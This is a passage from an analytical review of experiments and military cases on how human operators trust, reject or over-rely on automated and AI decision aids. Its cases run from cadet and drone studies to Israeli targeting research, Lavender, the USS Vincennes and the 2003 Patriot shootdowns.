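The size of the aversion figure suggests that the 516 trials were not all disagreements. Correct advice can contradict only a wrong answer, so if they had all been disagreements, cadets must have been wrong at first on at least 44% of the easy trials, although they had been right on 77% during practice. A separate analysis restricted to trials with wrong AI advice supports the same conclusion. It puts automation bias at 8.3% among cadets and 18.2% among the public, about twice the original percentages, as one would expect if half of the trials behind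 those original percentages had correct advice.

Under this coding, even an operator who never makes a mistake and never needs advice would appear highly averse.

| Share of all easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public | Someone who is always right and never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Kept the first answer after correct advice, or "aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% | 50% |

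The coding would also explain why aversion appeared much more common than automation bias in both groups. People who keep their first answers will score close to 50% for aversion and close to zero for bias, whatever they think of AI.

The cadets and the public had similar aversion figures, but a rough correction suggests that their rates of refusing correct advice may have differed. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had correct advice, they switched on about 29 of them. If their first answers were wrong as often as in practice, correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they refused it about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives a refusal rate of about 80%, which would make the cadets much less averse. But if the public's first answers were right 75% of the time in these rounds, instead of 52% as in practice, their refusal rate would be about 60%. A few more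 or fewer trials with correct advice would also change the cadets' rate considerably, so the published figures don't show whether the two groups differed.

Most refusals would not have been disuse, because the AI was designed to be right only about half the time, and cadets who were right on 77% of trials would have done worse by always following it. The cadets could not have known this from the descriptions of the AI, particularly when they read that it had been extensively tested. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

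The automation bias result is more secure, because people can switch to wrong advice only if it contradicts their own answer. But the experiment could detect only errors of commission, not errors of omission, because participants could not correct an answer when no advice appeared.

Cadets were also much better at the task, which may explain part of the gap. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only some of the effect of skill.

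Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% against 11.4%). Cadets also switched about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, so there is no sign that they particularly disliked algorithms. Overall switching rates in the study's summary tables are about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact percentages.

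The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets better calibrated. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, versus 43% of the public sample. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, so they had less exposure to modern AI tools. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

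Neither survey tested how people respond after seeing an AI make an error. Participants received feedback during practice, before any advice appeared, and the researchers describe no feedback in the later rounds.

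## Whether trust returns after an error

A loss of trust that lasts ten minutes does much less harm than one that lasts for months, but researchers have to keep measuring trust after the error to tell them apart. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, note that most earlier studies relied on a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation on teams of people and machines, describes a life cycle in which people form trust, lose it after a violation, regain it during repair, and hold it steady in between. These phases can repeat and come in any order, so an operator may lose and regain trust in the same aid many times.

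### How trust changes from trial to trial

Yang and colleagues had 75 adults rate their trust in an algorithm after each of 40 trials of a memory test. Participants first studied 150 pictures. On each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the algorithm's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong.

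The algorithm's errors changed trust more than its correct recommendations did. But trust does not have to decline over time, because a good aid is right much more often than it is wrong. An aid with 90% reliability gives nine correct recommendations for every error, so trust holds steady even if each error lowers trust nine times as much as a correct recommendation raises it. With 70% reliability, trust holds steady only if an error has no more than about 2.3 times the effect of a correct recommendation. Yang and colleagues also describe a pattern they call stabilisation, in which an average person's trust settles after repeated use of the same automation.

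Trust in the algorithm fell more after an error when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The algorithm had performed equally badly either way, so Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. An operator who catches an aid's error may therefore lose less trust in the aid than one who follows it and makes a mistake. There was weaker evidence that trust also fell more when the participant's first answer had been right, which fits the damage that errors on easy cases do to trust.

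### Use of the automation after a fault

In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could run two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them to the automation, so their trust could be compared with their use of it. According to Yang and colleagues, the 1992 experiment had 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, and participants rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was working and dropped sharply after each fault.

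Trust then took time to recover. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation based on four experiments with the plant, reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. A single trust rating could therefore understate the loss if taken just after a fault, before its full effect, or several trials later, when trust had partly recovered.

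Participants' use of the automation changed much less than their trust, since they seldom switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control, even after a failure. This is good evidence that one visible error does not regularly make people abandon automation, because otherwise many participants would have switched the faulty pump to manual and left it there. However, the first fault came only after 25 trials, when participants had plenty of experience with the plant. The same inertia also kept people on manual control if they had started there.

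Other results from simulated plants seem to conflict with this. Lee found that trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. In a similar study published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted it.

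These findings could arise even if participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control. Suppose one participant distrusts a pump's automatic control and runs the pump by hand all day, while another trusts it and leaves the pump on automatic. Trust will correlate strongly with use of the automation, though neither participant has reacted to a fault. Such a correlation shows that trust matters to how people divide work with the automation, but not that they give up the automation when it fails.

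How much people use automation also varies between studies. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with undergraduates and introduced various errors in the pasteuriser. The undergraduates still used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in the 1996 experiment.

People can also respond to a fault by watching the automation more closely. Lee found that participants monitored untrusted automation more often, as did Muir and Moray. Closer monitoring takes attention away from other work, but it lets the operator see when the automation is working properly again. An operator who switches the automation off may miss this.

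### When the operator cannot see the aid being right

How much he loses depends on the kind of aid. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish automation whose performance people can observe at any time from automation they can judge only while using it. An air traffic controller can see how the radar is working even when he does not accept its information, but people cannot tell how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works until they use it. When the Army's drone operators land by hand, they likewise cannot see whether the automatic landing feature would have succeeded.

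Excessive distrust of an aid is harder to correct than excessive trust, because an operator who switches the aid off will not see its successes, while one who trusts it too much keeps using it and may notice its errors.

In the earlier example, the poorly informed operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, below his own accuracy of 75%, after an error on the first slide. If he can still check the aid's verdicts while he works alone, two correct ones will lead him to use it again. If the aid gives no verdicts while it is off, he has no reason to change his estimate, and he continues to do worse than he would with the aid.

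An operator who has rejected the aid after an error could decide whether to trust it again by trying it on two more slides. Even if the aid were right only 60% of the time, following it on those slides would add just 0.3 errors on average. If it is right 90% of the time, there is an 81% chance that it will be right on both slides, which would give the operator good reason to use it again. But this works only if the operator learns the right answers, and a trial might be dangerous on a real watch.

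Gao and Lee's mathematical model gives a less pessimistic picture. It represents an operator's belief about the automation's capability with two rules, which can be written in simplified form as:

while he can observe it: new belief = old belief + *k* × (true capability − old belief)

while he cannot: new belief = old belief + *m* × (initial belief − old belief)

The fractions *k* and *m* set how quickly the belief changes, and *k* depends on how clearly the display shows the automation's performance. Trust follows the belief with a delay. Under the first rule, the operator gradually learns how good the automation is, while under the second, the operator's belief drifts back toward where it started.

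If the operator's estimate began at 90% and fell to 60% after an error, it would therefore recover without his seeing the aid again. With *m* set at 0.1 for each slide, it would pass 75% after seven slides. But if he had started at 70% and raised his estimate only through experience, it would drift back to 70% and he would continue to work alone. In this model, first impressions matter most when people have stopped using the automation.

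The drift is an assumption about psychology, since a person who kept an exact tally would not change his estimate without new evidence. It may be realistic if the memory of an error fades. The model also includes a threshold, so an operator switches from one form of control to the other only when his preference is strong enough. A moderate loss of trust may therefore not make him switch, as in the pasteurisation plant.

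### Early and late errors

If an operator stops observing an aid when he stops using it, the order of its errors matters even if he keeps an exact tally of its performance. An early error can lead him to stop using the aid before he has seen enough to judge how good it is.

Suppose the poorly informed operator permanently stops using the aid the first time his estimate falls below 75%. The aid is right 90% of the time, its errors occur at random, and he learns the right answer on every slide until he stops using it. The table shows the chance that he eventually abandons the aid.

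| Verdicts seen so far | Chance of eventually abandoning the aid |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2, all correct | 9% |
| 5, all correct | 2% |
| 10, all correct | 0.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the abandonments come from an error on the first or second slide. By contrast, the well-informed operator, who starts with the equivalent of 18 correct verdicts and two errors, has about a 0.1% chance of ever abandoning the aid. Both operators weigh the evidence correctly at each step, so an early error can cause lasting disuse even in someone with no special dislike of machines.

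The experiments on timing do not test this prediction. Sanchez's results on recent errors suggest that people partly recover from early ones, but his participants could keep observing the warning system throughout the session. In Lee and Moray's plant, the faults came too late to show what happens when automation fails at the outset.

A direct test would give all participants the same aid, place its first error early for some and late for others, and let them switch it off. For half of the participants, the aid's verdicts would stay visible even after they switched it off. If the reasoning above is right, early errors should cause much more lasting disuse among those who cannot see the verdicts. The test would be most useful with serving operators, because the best evidence on how their trust changes after a first error comes from an experiment in which they could not refuse the aid.

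### A drone's mistake in a house search

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran that experiment online with 64 civilians and 65 military participants recruited through the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants watched first-person videos, recorded in virtual reality, of someone searching two abandoned buildings. In each building, a small drone flew ahead and gave spoken advice on every floor.

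On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of a hazard. On the second, it wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the person in the video then came upon either a thief, who ran away, or a smoking homemade bomb, which did not explode. Participants rated their trust before this error, directly after it, and after the drone's advice on the third floor. They answered eight questions on a six-point scale.

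| Average trust | Before the error | Directly after it | After the third advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military participants | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Trust among civilians fell by about 1.7 points and then rose by 0.6, recovering about a third of the loss. Among military participants it fell by about 1.5 points and then rose by 0.7, recovering about half. Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, so the slightly better recovery in the military group is not good evidence of a real difference.

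The steep drop may have been reasonable. By the second rating, the drone had been right once and wrong once, and its error could have killed someone. A person with little other information should lower their estimate considerably after such a record.

The recovery is more surprising because participants gave the third rating before they learned whether the drone's third piece of advice was correct. Kox and colleagues suggest that the absence of further danger reassured the participants. The rise would also fit Gao and Lee's assumption that people drift back toward their first impression, although the experiment was not designed to test it. A longer search with more correct advice might have restored more trust.

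The researchers also had the drone state how certain it was in one building, for example that it had found the floor clear "with 70% certainty". In the other building, it gave the same advice without a percentage. Across the three ratings, both groups trusted the drone more when it gave a percentage, by 0.26 points among civilians and 0.19 among military participants.

Among civilians, the stated certainty also reduced the drop in trust. They trusted the two drones about equally before the error, but afterwards they trusted the one that had given a percentage 0.43 points more. This was sensible, because a drone that is 70% certain should be wrong about three times in ten, so a single error does not contradict the percentage. In the military group, the stated certainty had no statistically significant effect on the drop (p = 0.092).

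After the error, half the participants in each group heard the drone blame a faulty camera and add, "I am sorry this put you in danger." The other half heard nothing. Civilians who heard the apology regained 0.80 points of trust, compared with 0.34 for those who did not. In the military group, the apology made no significant difference to how much trust participants regained (p = 0.174).

Some military participants said that colleagues commonly admit a mistake by saying "I was wrong" but seldom say "I am sorry", so the wording may have seemed out of place. The effects may also exist in both groups, with the military sample too small to detect them. Kox and colleagues did not directly test whether the effects differed between the groups, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that they did. The groups also differed in sex and age, since all the military participants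 were men and some were in their forties, while no civilian was over 30.

The experiment measured participants' trust in the drone but not their reliance on it. Participants watched a video of someone walking through the buildings, so they could not ignore the drone's advice, search more carefully or switch it off. Kox and colleagues had planned to let participants walk through the buildings in virtual reality, but had to use videos because of COVID-19 restrictions. Military participants lost much of their trust after one serious error and soon regained some of it, but the experiment did not measure how many would have stopped using the drone.

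### Apologies, explanations and deliberate choices

An earlier experiment came slightly closer to measuring reliance. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, had 66 people, most of them students, play a game in which they returned to a military base with a robot that warned them of enemies. The robot's first advice was correct. Its second was to keep moving, and the player then ran into an enemy and had to fight. The robot admitted its mistake to every player and gave some of them an explanation, an expression of regret, or both.

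Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the robot's error, then rose to 4.44 after its third piece of advice, before players learned whether that advice was correct. They had regained about 40% of the lost trust. Players also rated how likely they were to follow each piece of advice. Their average rating rose from 5.85 to 6.09 after the robot's correct warning, then fell to 4.43 after its error. The researchers describe this as a six-point scale, but an average of 6.09 would require at least seven points.

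Players therefore remained much less willing to follow the robot even after some of their trust had returned. They only reported what they intended to do, and did not have to act on their answer when the game resumed. None of the apologies had a significant effect on this stated willingness.

The evidence that apologies restored trust is also weaker than it first appears. Trust rose clearly only among players who heard both regret and an explanation. But their trust had fallen the most after the error, before any apology, so they had more to regain. Players who heard neither finished with higher trust than those who heard both. With only 14 to 18 people in each group, chance differences between the groups could have produced much of the apparent benefit.

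In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues compared an error with a deliberate decision that put someone at risk. Forty-four students followed either a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot on two simulated reconnaissance missions. This partner was supposed to steer them around explosives, but in each mission one went off a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time.

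Students rated three parts of their partner's trustworthiness on a five-point scale: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (concern for the student's welfare) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles).

| | Before the explosion | Directly after it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, explained as an error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, explained as a choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
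| Benevolence, explained as an error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, explained as a choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, explained as an error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, explained as a choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner attributed the error to its sensor, students' ratings of its benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting level, but students regained less than half of their lost confidence in its ability. Their remaining doubt may be reasonable, since a weak sensor could miss the next explosive too. Some students blamed only the sensor, which could explain why the admission did not further lower their opinion of the partner's ability.

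Every student heard an explanation in both missions, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one, though the house search suggests that some would have. The comparison of the two explanations is more reliable, because the same students heard both and the researchers varied the order. Ratings of the partner's benevolence rose when it described the danger as a mistake and fell further when it described the danger as a choice.

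Kox and colleagues expected students to judge the robot's errors more harshly than the human's, and the human's risky choices more harshly than the robot's, but found neither difference. With 22 students in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also characters on a screen that could not answer questions. Whether the partner was a soldier or a robot, students rated it about one point less benevolent after hearing that it had knowingly exposed them to danger than after hearing that it had made a mistake.

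## Decisions to use lethal force, in experiments and in operations

In most of the experiments so far, participants who answered wrongly lost a few points or a small payment. An officer who approves a strike on bad advice may kill civilians, and one who rejects good advice may leave an enemy free to attack. Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that such stakes would increase disuse. Researchers have since asked military participants to make decisions about lethal force, but only on a screen.

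### Targeting advice from an officer or a machine

The largest such study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision aid used in military targeting. Participants read about possible strikes and decided whether to approve them. Some received intelligence on the target from the aid, and others received it from human intelligence officers.

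Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The journal article's abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in full in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion.

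The weaker claim is probably safer. A reader commenting on the article at Schneier's blog said the second experiment added explanatory data, with three items of source material for each strike. If so, the evidence that detail closed the gap comes partly from comparing two experiments, whose participants may also have differed. The gap may also still exist but be too small to detect in one experiment.

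Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions participants seeing the aid make a mistake. The experiments compare attitudes to human and algorithmic advice, so the researchers are using "algorithmic aversion" in the broad sense of preferring human advice. West Point cadets showed no such preference, but they were identifying aircraft in a task where no lives were at stake.

### When refusing a strike is a mistake

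It is tempting to conclude that high stakes make people trust machines less. But the same pattern could appear even if participants' trust in the aid never changed. Suppose that an officer approves a strike only if the expected military gain exceeds the expected harm to civilians nearby:

approve if *p* × *V* > *C*, that is, if *p* > *C* / *V*

Here *p* is the probability that the target is genuine, *V* is the value of hitting a genuine target, and *C* is the harm to civilians, in the same units. This is cruder than any legal or moral test. It also leaves out the death of a person misidentified as a fighter, and counting that death would raise the threshold for every strike. Suppose the officer thinks human intelligence is right 90% of the time and the aid 80%.

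| Civilian harm as a share of the target's value (*C* / *V*) | Intelligence from human officers | Intelligence from the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.85 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.95 | Refuse | Refuse |

The officer trusts the aid slightly less than the human officers in every row, but this changes his decision only in the second. If participants reasoned roughly this way, a small difference in trust would have affected their decisions when collateral damage was heavy but not when it was low. The experiments therefore support the prediction that people reject an aid more often when civilians are at risk, but they do not show that the risk lowers people's trust in the aid.

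Collateral damage can change whether striking or holding fire is the better choice, because it makes striking worse without changing the consequences of holding fire. Making every error equally more harmful would not change which choice is better.

Whether the refusal in the second row is a mistake depends on how accurate the two sources are. If both are right 90% of the time, the officer should have approved the aid's target too by his own standard, and refusing it was disuse. If both are right only 80% of the time, he was correct to refuse the aid's target but should also have refused the human officers' target. The gap in approval rates is the same in both cases, so it could reflect too little trust in the machine or too much in colleagues.

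International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, permits combatants to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, as Shereshevsky points out, so the law does not treat an unapproved strike as a failure. Armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. An officer who demands better evidence before risking civilians' lives may be using the aid correctly, and counting all such refusals as algorithm aversion would treat caution as a defect.

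### Australian cadets and labelled video

An Australian experiment had a clearer standard for right and wrong decisions. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Participants watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, each showing an unknown person, and could fire by clicking on the person. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

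In one set of clips the person carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The researchers gave a third of the clips correct labels, a third incorrect labels and a third no labels. The labels imitated the output of AI object-recognition software. They counted a decision as correct if it complied with the law and the orders.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

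The cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model (a standard way of estimating probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes), the cadets were right about 93% of the time when they saw a rifle in the higher-resolution clips but only about 29% of the time when they saw a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could therefore improve many decisions in those clips, but few in the clips with a gun or a phone, where the cadets were already right about 95% of the time.

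Even so, ignoring the labels was not clearly disuse. The cadets were right on about 61% of the higher-resolution rifle and camera clips taken together, and they would have done worse by always following the labels, half of which were wrong. A cadet might have done better still by relying on his own judgment when he saw a rifle and consulting the label when he was unsure, if he could tell when he was unsure.

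The experiment is also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the higher-resolution rifle and camera clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error includes a rise in correct decisions about cameras from 29% to about 38%.

Unlike the Israeli participants, some cadets probably saw the aid err, because a wrong label appeared on the screen beside the object. The experiment measured the cadets' actions but not their trust. No group saw only correct labels, so the results cannot show whether the wrong labels led cadets to ignore the correct ones. The cadets might have ignored all labels from the beginning.

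### What senior US officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the senior officers from whom the US military draws its generals and admirals. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which randomly combines several features in each scenario so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

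Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology to fight an equally powerful enemy. The scenarios differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, its degree of autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died. After each scenario the officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

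Officers trusted the technology more when humans kept some control over it, when it put fewer civilians at risk, and when international rules governed it. They also trusted it more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, by 0.07, or a little over a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Precision made a larger difference, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so on average these officers still trusted the technology when it was used for strikes or was only moderately precise.

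Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the officers only gave ratings, so his results concern trust and not reliance. The ratings were fairly consistent, since officers gave the same answer 87% of the time when he repeated a scenario. However, we cannot infer from them how often an officer would refuse a particular recommendation, or what an officer would do after seeing the technology fail. In some scenarios the officers read that many civilians had died, which is very different from having approved the strike themselves.

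### Rapid approvals in Gaza

According to press reports about the war in Gaza, officers seem to have rejected almost none of the output of Lavender, an Israeli military system. Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The scores range from 1 to 100, according to Responsible Statecraft.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person was male, according to the summary in Longreads (2024). *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that, according to the journalists' sources, the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and an internal assessment had found about one in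 ten identifications to be wrong. Officers reportedly knew of these errors and kept approving targets.

The Israeli military disputes the investigation's account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that listing a person in it does not by itself make an attack on them lawful. It told The Jerusalem Post, in *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that trained people make the decisions. No independent body has audited the one-in-ten figure, and the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own routine.

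But if the reports are accurate, they are a serious objection to using *Black Box Warfare* as a guide to war. Several differences between the experiments and the operations room might explain the contrast.

One of Schneier's readers raised the possibility that some participants wanted to appear careful because they knew researchers were observing them. That could easily make people approve fewer strikes than they would in war, but it does less to explain why they approved fewer when the source was the machine. Each group dealt with one source, so participants in both groups had the same reason to look careful. Observation would explain the gap only if people thought that doubting AI looked especially responsible.

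Time pressure is a more convincing explanation. One person would need about 206 hours to check 37,000 names for 20 seconds each, and more than 12,000 hours to check them for 20 minutes each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. The concern extends to other armed forces. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

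A short time limit does not always make people follow a machine, though. The Australian cadets also had about 20 seconds, and the labels barely affected them. They could look at the person on the screen and judge for themselves. An officer given a name and a score can form an independent judgment only by going back to the raw intelligence, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

Command policy may matter even more. Early in the war, according to the investigation, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying data. An officer who privately doubted the system might still have approved its targets because his commanders expected him to, a pressure that participants in the experiments did not face. His approvals would then reflect the policy and be poor evidence that he trusted the system.

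The experiments recruited a broad group of military personnel, while the investigation relied on six intelligence officers who chose to talk to journalists. Officers troubled by what they had done may have been more willing to come forward, and their units may not have been typical. The mood in the first weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023 was also exceptional. According to the same blog comment that described the second experiment, participants in *Black Box Warfare* who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes.

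Yet the two bodies of evidence may be compatible. Suppose officers spend 20 seconds on each target and approve 95% of those that come from human analysts and 90% of those that come from an automated aid. A researcher who compares the two sources would correctly find aversion to the algorithm, and a journalist who watches the officers work would correctly report that they rubber-stamp its suggestions. Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but comparing sources cannot reveal whether people accept both with too little checking.

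The press reports do not show how long the same officers spent on targets proposed by human analysts. If they spent 20 seconds on those as well, the pace of the war or the rules for approving strikes would explain the short checks, and replacing the machine with more analysts would not have made the checks more careful.

Moderate algorithm aversion would do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90 of the 100 human-found targets but only half of the AI-generated ones, they would still approve about 9,100 AI-generated targets a year, roughly a hundred times as many. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that such speed made mass bombardment look like thousands of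 legally defensible decisions.

### Experiments with soldiers and real weapons

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army programme that collected data from 114 soldiers in six settings, ranging from a table-top wargame to live fire. Researchers followed units in the field with cameras and audio recorders, and used the problems they saw to build a more realistic virtual environment.

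In one exercise, 18 soldiers used an armed drone to drop training rounds on targets. The researchers assigned them to three groups that differed in how well the drone performed, and gave them trust questionnaires before training, after training and after using the drone. This is close to the experiment needed to test how operators respond to visible errors, with serving soldiers and actual equipment. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. A four-legged robot with a gun also malfunctioned, so only four of its six operators could complete a round of practice.

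Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing the data when they described the programme. With about six soldiers in each group, the drone exercise could detect only very large differences. Answers to their new questionnaire did not group together as answers about trust should, and some items combined two questions. Even live fire at practice targets involves no enemy, so it lacks much of the fear and confusion of a real engagement.

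### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and helped the crew direct weapons at them. Writers on automation sometimes cite the case as an example of people rejecting a machine that was right.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed that the airliner was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but members of the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

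Algorithm aversion, even in the broad sense, requires that a person receive advice and reject it. Aegis did not advise the crew that the aircraft was an airliner, though it had the altitude and transponder code, from which a person could have worked that out. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on his crew to read it to him from smaller screens. He seems to have acted on false reports of the data, without ever deciding that the system was wrong.

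Algorithm aversion in the narrow sense also requires an earlier error by the system. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and it did not trace the crew's judgement to any such error. Fogarty attributed the judgement to stress, fixation on the task, and an unconscious distortion of the data to fit what the crew expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had reason to expect an attack because they were already in a battle and had been warned about Iranian F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the airport where the airliner had taken off.

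In one respect the crew relied on equipment too much. They began to believe the aircraft was an F-14 when an operator picked up a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. The investigation concluded that he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it could receive a genuine signal from a military aircraft on the ground. He did not check the reading adequately. Some later analysts have also suggested that a crew member looked up the altitude under an old track number, which the system had since given to a different aircraft that was descending. If so, he believed the display completely.

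One officer on the Vincennes correctly warned the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the attack still went ahead. The crew therefore did not simply prefer people to machines, and the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. It shows that a crew under attack can misread and misreport correct information. An experiment will miss this failure if it gives each participant a clear recommendation on an uncluttered screen.

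### The Patriot accidents

The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a better-supported case of over-reliance. Patriot is a US air defence system that can classify an incoming object and, in some modes, fire at it with little human involvement. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

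Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the criteria for this classification were too broad, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had not identified the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

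The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot operations in its 2005 report as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. It observed that this approach would suit a heavy missile attack. In the Iraq war, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a very small error rate was dangerous. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would produce about four false missile reports and nine correct ones, so nearly a third would be wrong. Crews had trained against mass attacks, in which nearly every such report would be right, so they had little reason to expect so many false ones.

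Judged by the outcome, the crews were wrong to follow the classification, but they may not have been careless. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not easily check what they were seeing, and if the missile had been real, a delay might have killed them. The inquiries place much of the responsibility on the classification rules, the equipment and the training, all of which other people had chosen.

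The two fatal accidents were ten days apart, long enough for news of the first to reach other Patriot units. Even after the system's grave and public error, a second crew engaged a friendly aircraft. This does not show that those soldiers still trusted Patriot, because nobody measured their trust, and their orders and the system's settings limited how they could act on any doubts.

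## Measures that keep operators using a good aid

The Patriot crews learned in training to trust their system, and they shot down two friendly aircraft. A remedy for disuse could do similar harm if it only makes operators more willing to accept advice. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how often operators reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

For example, an operator who is right 75% of the time might disagree with an aid 100 times. At first he accepts the aid's answer in 40 of those cases. An enthusiastic briefing then persuades him to accept it in 60, but he is no better at telling which answers are right. The table shows the effect with three different aids, assuming their errors are independent of his.

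| Aid's reliability | Disagreements in which the aid is right | Extra correct advice accepted | Extra wrong advice accepted | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 fewer |
| 75% | 50 | 10 | 10 | None |
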